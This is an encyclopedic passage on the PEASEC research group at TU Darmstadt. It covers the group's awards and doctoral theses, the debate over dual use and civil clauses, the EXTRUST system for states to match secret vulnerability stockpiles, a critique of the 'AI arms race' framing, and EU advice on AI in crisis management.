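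The most competitive of his honours is the Best Paper Award from the 2024 CHI conference, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Kaufhold, Reuter and colleagues won it for a design case study with computer emergency response teams, which deal with attacks on IT systems. The title quotes one complaint, "We Do Not Have the Capacity to Monitor All Media". The fire chief with 40 windows in the Siegen study had much the same problem. The researchers built software that collects and analyses information about cyber threats so that staff don't have to search for it all themselves.

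Other awards went to the group or its members. In 2020, TU Darmstadt gave PEASEC a special Athene Prize, which shares only its name with the cybersecurity centre, for interdisciplinary teaching in computer science, peace and security. PairSonic, by Putz, Haesler and Hollick, won a Best Paper Award at the 2024 CSCW conference. Reuter was not an author. Martin Hagemeier won a prize from the Association of Friends of TU Darmstadt for a master's thesis on the security of subsea data cables, and several doctoral theses from the group have also won prizes.

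Reuter (2025) counted seven awards in *PEASEC 2025*, his review of the following year. The group's news for 2026 lists an honourable mention at CHI PLAY, a conference on games and play, for research on deceptive designs in children's apps.

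## Doctoral students and research on dual use, cyber arms control and AI

Thirteen people have completed doctorates at PEASEC. Kaufhold was the first, in June 2020, and PEASEC celebrated the tenth in early 2025.

| Name | Year | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Marc-André Kaufhold | 2020 | Refining information in crises |
| Thea Riebe | 2022 | Assessing dual-use information technology |
| Thomas Reinhold | 2023 | Cyber arms control and de-escalation |
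| Jasmin Haunschild | 2023 | Citizens' role in public safety |
| Franz Kuntke | 2023 | Farm technology that works in a crisis |
| Sebastian Linsner | 2024 | Helping users decide which data to disclose |
| Katrin Hartwig | 2024 | Tools that help users deal with misinformation |
| Steffen Haesler | 2024 | How citizens organise themselves digitally in crises |
| Markus Bayer | 2024 | Deep learning on cybersecurity texts when data is scarce |
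| Stefka Schmid | 2025 | Technology and security in international relations |
| Philipp Kühn | 2025 | Automated intelligence on cyber threats |
| Tom Biselli | 2025 | Privacy and misinformation from the user's side |
| Laura Guntrum | probably 2026 | Digital technology in activism in the Global South |

Guntrum probably completed her doctorate in 2026, since PEASEC counted three completed doctorates in 2025, those of Schmid, Kühn and Biselli. In 2026 she won first place in the Weizenbaum prize of FIfF, a German association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility.

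Schmid and Guntrum hold the title Dr. phil., which German universities award in the humanities and social sciences. The other eleven have degrees in natural science or engineering. The research subjects are more mixed than the degrees, since Riebe and Reinhold, both computer scientists, wrote on security policy.

In 2026 Kaufhold also completed a habilitation, the further qualification that German universities traditionally expect of future professors. The thesis is about using machine learning and interactive visualisation to analyse public data on cybersecurity. Hartwig held a substitute professorship in the winter of 2025/26.

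### Dual use and civil clauses

The term dual use can refer to helpful and harmful uses as well as civilian and military ones. For example, the kind of software Kühn studies, which gathers reports of security holes from public sources, could help a hospital repair its systems or help an attacker decide which hospital to attack.

The German Rectors' Conference, which represents the country's universities, argued in an April resolution that the term "dual use" is losing precision because almost any research can have civilian as well as security or defence applications (HRK, 2026). That is a fair objection to using the term as a yes-or-no label, but a weaker one to asking how likely a particular misuse is and who could prevent it.

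Technology assessment examines what a technology may lead to while people can still change its design or the rules for it. Riebe applied it to information technology in her dissertation, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs*, which she defended on 7 November 2022. In a 2022 article listed in PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), Schmid, Riebe and Reuter combined several methods to analyse how AI spreads between civilian and defence research. In 2025 Riebe, Reuter and two colleagues published a study of how the defence industry talks about human control of autonomous weapons.

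A civil clause (Zivilklausel) is a German university's commitment to do research only for peaceful or civilian purposes. Such a clause depends on separating civilian from military research, which dual use makes difficult. The clauses have also met political opposition. In *Zum Abschuss freigegeben*, Stemmler (2026) reported for the left-wing daily junge Welt that Bavaria's constitutional court had ruled that the state may forbid civil clauses but may not force universities to cooperate with the armed forces.

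*Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026), a chapter of Germany's annual peace report, the Friedensgutachten, called both kinds of compulsion counterproductive. The European Union was meanwhile discussing whether to allow a limited amount of dual-use work in its next research programme. The programme has so far been purely civilian.

Riebe and Jürgen Altmann of TU Dortmund wrote a statement against undermining the separation of civilian and military research for FONAS, an association of technical peace researchers. The statement appears in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025).

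PEASEC has mainly helped to publicise the debate. In late 2025 it reported on a discussion of the Manhattan Project, dual use and civil clauses that drew almost 200 people, and advertised a FONAS meeting on the future of the clauses. In 2026 it announced the publication of an extensive inventory of civil clauses at German universities. An inventory is useful because judging what a ban would change requires knowing which universities have a clause and what it covers.

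### Reinhold's thesis on cyber arms control

Reinhold defended his thesis on 15 September 2023, with Reuter as supervisor and first examiner. According to PEASEC's *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), he started from the fact that many established arms control measures don't work in cyberspace. It is even hard to say what counts as a weapon there. He looked for methods in other parts of computer science that might help, and developed three of them far enough to show the idea:

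- a way to classify cyberweapons by technical features that one can measure
- a way for a state to show plausibly that it had no part in a cyberattack
- a way for states to reduce their stockpiles of software vulnerabilities together

Reinhold and Kühn built the stockpile system, EXTRUST, with Reuter and two Darmstadt cryptographers, Daniel Günther and Thomas Schneider. TU Darmstadt reported that EXTRUST won the CROSSING Collaboration Award for 2022.

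Cyberweapons rely on security holes, called vulnerabilities, and on exploits, the means of using them. Armed forces and intelligence services secretly collect both. Suppose two rival states have each found the same flaw in a common router. By keeping it secret, each leaves its own companies and hospitals open to attack by the other. Both might prefer that the manufacturer fix it, but neither knows that the other has found it, and neither will show the other its list of vulnerabilities.

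*EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) uses secure multi-party computation to get around this. In this branch of cryptography, several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own data secret. The states compute an agreed function of their secret lists and learn only the result, as if they had all handed their lists to a trusted outsider who announced only the matches.

### How EXTRUST finds a match

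1. Each state describes every flaw by three things: the class of weakness, the affected platform and the name of the vulnerable function. There is no free text, because two experts would hardly ever word it the same way. A flaw that affects several platforms gets a separate entry for each.
2. A hash function turns each description into a string of 256 bits. The same description always gives the same string.
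3. The state attaches two random keys to each entry, one meaning "no match" and the other "match".
4. The states agree on a common list length. Those with fewer entries fill up their lists with random dummies, which hide the size of their stockpiles. Each state then sorts its list by hash.
5. In the joint calculation, the computers first check that every list is in order, and exclude any state that has cheated on this. They then merge the lists, so that identical hashes end up next to each other, and compare neighbours. If two neighbours are equal, the calculation releases their "match" keys. If they differ, it releases the "no match" keys.
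6. The calculation shuffles the released keys and shows them to everyone. Each state looks for its own.

In a small example, State A knows of flaws in a mail server and a router, while State B knows of the same router flaw and one in a phone. Short numbers represent the hashes, and letters represent the keys. A lowercase letter means "no match" and an uppercase letter means "match".

| State | Flaw | Hash | Keys attached | Keys released |
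|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mail server | 17 | p, P | p, p |
| A | Router | 42 | q, Q | q, Q |
| B | Router | 42 | r, R | R, r |
| B | Phone | 63 | s, S | s, s |

The merged list is 17, 42, 42, 63. Each entry is compared with its neighbour on either side, or with a blank where the list ends, which produces eight keys. State A finds its Q among them and knows that someone else has the router flaw. State B likewise finds its R. B can also see the two p's, but real keys are long random numbers, so only A knows that p belongs to a mail server.

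With three or more states, state A would learn that at least one other state has the flaw, but not which one. The states could also change the rule to look for flaws that at least three of them hold, or flaws that both China and the United States hold along with some others. EXTRUST does not report anything to the manufacturer, so the states still have to decide whether to do that.

The team's first prototype stored the hashes on a blockchain that every state could copy. Any state could check for matches without asking the others, but it could also guess descriptions, hash them and look for them in its own copy unnoticed. The final version prevents this by requiring the states to run each check together. Reinhold and colleagues had wanted states to be able to check independently but considered secrecy more important, which seems right for information that governments guard so closely.

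### Running time

The expensive part of the calculation is a type of logical step called an AND gate, because the computers have to exchange messages for each one. The researchers estimated the running time with a random circuit that had as many AND gates as EXTRUST would need, about 48 million. They used five servers and simulated a slow long-distance connection. The run took about 31 minutes on average. Their estimates for other sizes, in minutes, were as follows:

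| Entries per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The slowest case takes a little over eight hours, which is short enough for a check that states might run once a week. The time rises steeply with the number of states, so the system would not suit the whole United Nations. Reinhold and colleagues expect about five participants in practice. A larger group could hand the calculation to a few neutral institutions, much as the parties to the Iran nuclear deal relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it would have to trust those institutions not to collude.

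### Would states use it honestly?

A state could enter flaws it doesn't have. It might guess at a rival's holdings to see whether anything matches, or pretend to have a flaw so that the rival gives it up. Reinhold and colleagues consider this problem for the blockchain prototype and argue that cheating would defeat the purpose of a confidence-building measure, and that a state that regularly copied other entries would probably attract attention.

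In the final version, states can't copy each other's entries because they can't see them. A state could still guess, since the calculation doesn't prove that it has a working exploit. But guessing on a large scale would lengthen the list for everyone, and the other states would see that.

A state could also leave its best exploits off the list, and there is no technical remedy for this. Reinhold and colleagues point out that states have often accepted grey areas and possible non-compliance in arms control treaties. But a state that leaves out an exploit gives up the chance to find out whether a rival has the same one.

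To explain why a state would take part, the researchers assume that governments know an unrepaired flaw endangers their own systems, and that an exploit loses value once another state has it, since it may no longer work. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they don't guarantee disclosure. After a match, a government could quietly protect its own networks and keep using the exploit against third countries. It might even use the exploit sooner, before someone else reports the flaw.

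The descriptions are the least tested part of the system. If two experts choose slightly different weakness classes for the same flaw, the hashes will be completely different and EXTRUST will miss the match. Reinhold and colleagues accept missed matches more readily than false ones, because false matches would soon put states off. They leave it to later research whether experts working separately would produce the same description. However secure the cryptography is, nobody can say how much of an overlap the system would find until someone has tried this with real flaws.

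### Against the "AI arms race"

In a short paper on AI policy, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The Dangerous Image of the 'AI Arms Race'"), Schmid, Carlo Diehl (Goethe University Frankfurt) and Reuter (2025) argue that politicians should stop using the phrase "AI arms race". It implies that AI is a weapon and that one side's gain is the other's loss. They worry that it puts speed before safety and ethics and leaves little room for agreements, for example on autonomous weapons.

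They prefer "geopolitical innovation race", by which they mean that networks of companies, states and research institutes compete for technological supremacy while also working together. The paper summarises a longer article they published with Daniel Lambach in the journal *Geopolitics*, based on 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. They found that all three mix security with economic aims and national status, but that China relies on state direction, the EU stresses regulation, and the United States promotes an "ecosystem" of firms and researchers. Some Chinese documents mention AI weapons such as "killer bees", but all three powers more often describe AI as a key technology for the whole economy.

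The short paper's stated aim is to reconstruct how governments want to present the competition. Strategy papers are good evidence of that, but weaker evidence of what governments do. The ones it cites date from 2017 to 2021, and AI has become far more capable since then. The short paper itself notes that the American state and industry have moved closer together since 2025.

Their alternative also keeps the word "race", although they write that the race metaphor helps turn innovation into a geopolitical matter. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the label, is for governments to speak about AI in a more measured way and to strengthen international standards and regulation.

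The same argument appears in a chapter of the CNTR Monitor 2025, the yearly publication of the arms control research network CNTR. The network connects the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt with the universities of Darmstadt and Giessen, and the German Foreign Office funds it from 2023 to 2027. Leibniz-Institut für Friedens- und Konfliktforschung (2025) announced the issue, edited by Malte Göttsche, Kadri Reis and Christopher Daase, for 6 November.

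PEASEC contributed the chapter "Navigating AI in a Geopolitical Innovation Race". PEASEC's *CNTR Monitor 2025* (2025) credits it to Reuter and Schmid, while the reading list in nonproliferation.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* also names Diehl. Reuter also co-heads CNTR's research group on emerging disruptive technologies. Elsewhere in the issue, researchers examine AI that finds military targets and AI that could make chemical or biological weapons easier to produce. They also consider using AI to check compliance with arms control agreements, a task that can involve large amounts of data.

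### Advice to the European Commission

Reuter's advice on AI in disasters came out a month later. The European Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre had asked the Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism for independent advice on the opportunities and risks AI brings to crisis preparedness and response, and on how to reduce the risks. SAPEA, the part of the mechanism that represents Europe's academies, set up a working group of eight, chaired by Tina Comes of the German Aerospace Center and TU Delft. The other members were Verónica Bolón-Canedo, Joachim Denzler, Nick Jennings, Thomas Kox, Markus Reichstein, Andrej Zwitter and Reuter.

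The group published SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* on 11 December 2025. It was a rapid review, finished in less than six months instead of the usual nine to twelve. The members selected evidence from peer-reviewed studies and other reports, preferring recent work on AI, and ran no experiments of their own. A wider group of experts then reviewed the text.

They also set out criteria that a crisis centre can apply to any AI tool it is considering, instead of ranking products or giving AI tools a general score for maturity. A ranking would have dated quickly, and a general score could mislead, because a system that forecasts floods well in one river basin may fail in another where the water behaves differently or there are fewer sensors. Applying the criteria takes more work than consulting a list of approved products, but the answer will fit the centre's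 own circumstances.

The group found that AI does best at standardised tasks with a lot of data, especially in frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. It can monitor the environment, support early warnings, assess damage from satellite images and process social media posts. Processing posts is a familiar problem in crisis informatics, as emergency staff have long had more of them than they could read.

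AI was less suitable for new situations, highly varied contexts and cases where training data is lacking. The group wanted people to make decisions that involve moral choices or trade-offs. For example, a rescue service with one helicopter might have to choose between two villages to evacuate. Better models and more data may help with unfamiliar disasters, so evidence from 2025 will not settle that question for long. But a more accurate model would not determine who should answer for the choice between the villages.

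The group discussed how to build trust in AI but also warned against overconfidence in it, because having a person in charge is not enough if that person accepts whatever the computer suggests. The warning usefully balances PEASEC's smart speaker study, which measured success partly by how much users trusted a security check.

The review ends with a list of policy options, with the advantages and challenges of each. The main one is a European framework for preparing data before a crisis, so that countries can share it quickly while protecting privacy. Others include teaching crisis staff about AI, making Europe less dependent on outside technology, and settling who is legally responsible when several countries or private companies are involved. The group also proposed common benchmarks for AI tools. Reuter's group, PEASEC, adds in its summary, *Scientific Advice Mechanism to the European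 Commission with Professor Reuter as co-author*, that crisis services should be able to test tools under supervision before using them.

These are options for the Commission. The formal recommendations came from the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a separate body that used the review as its evidence.
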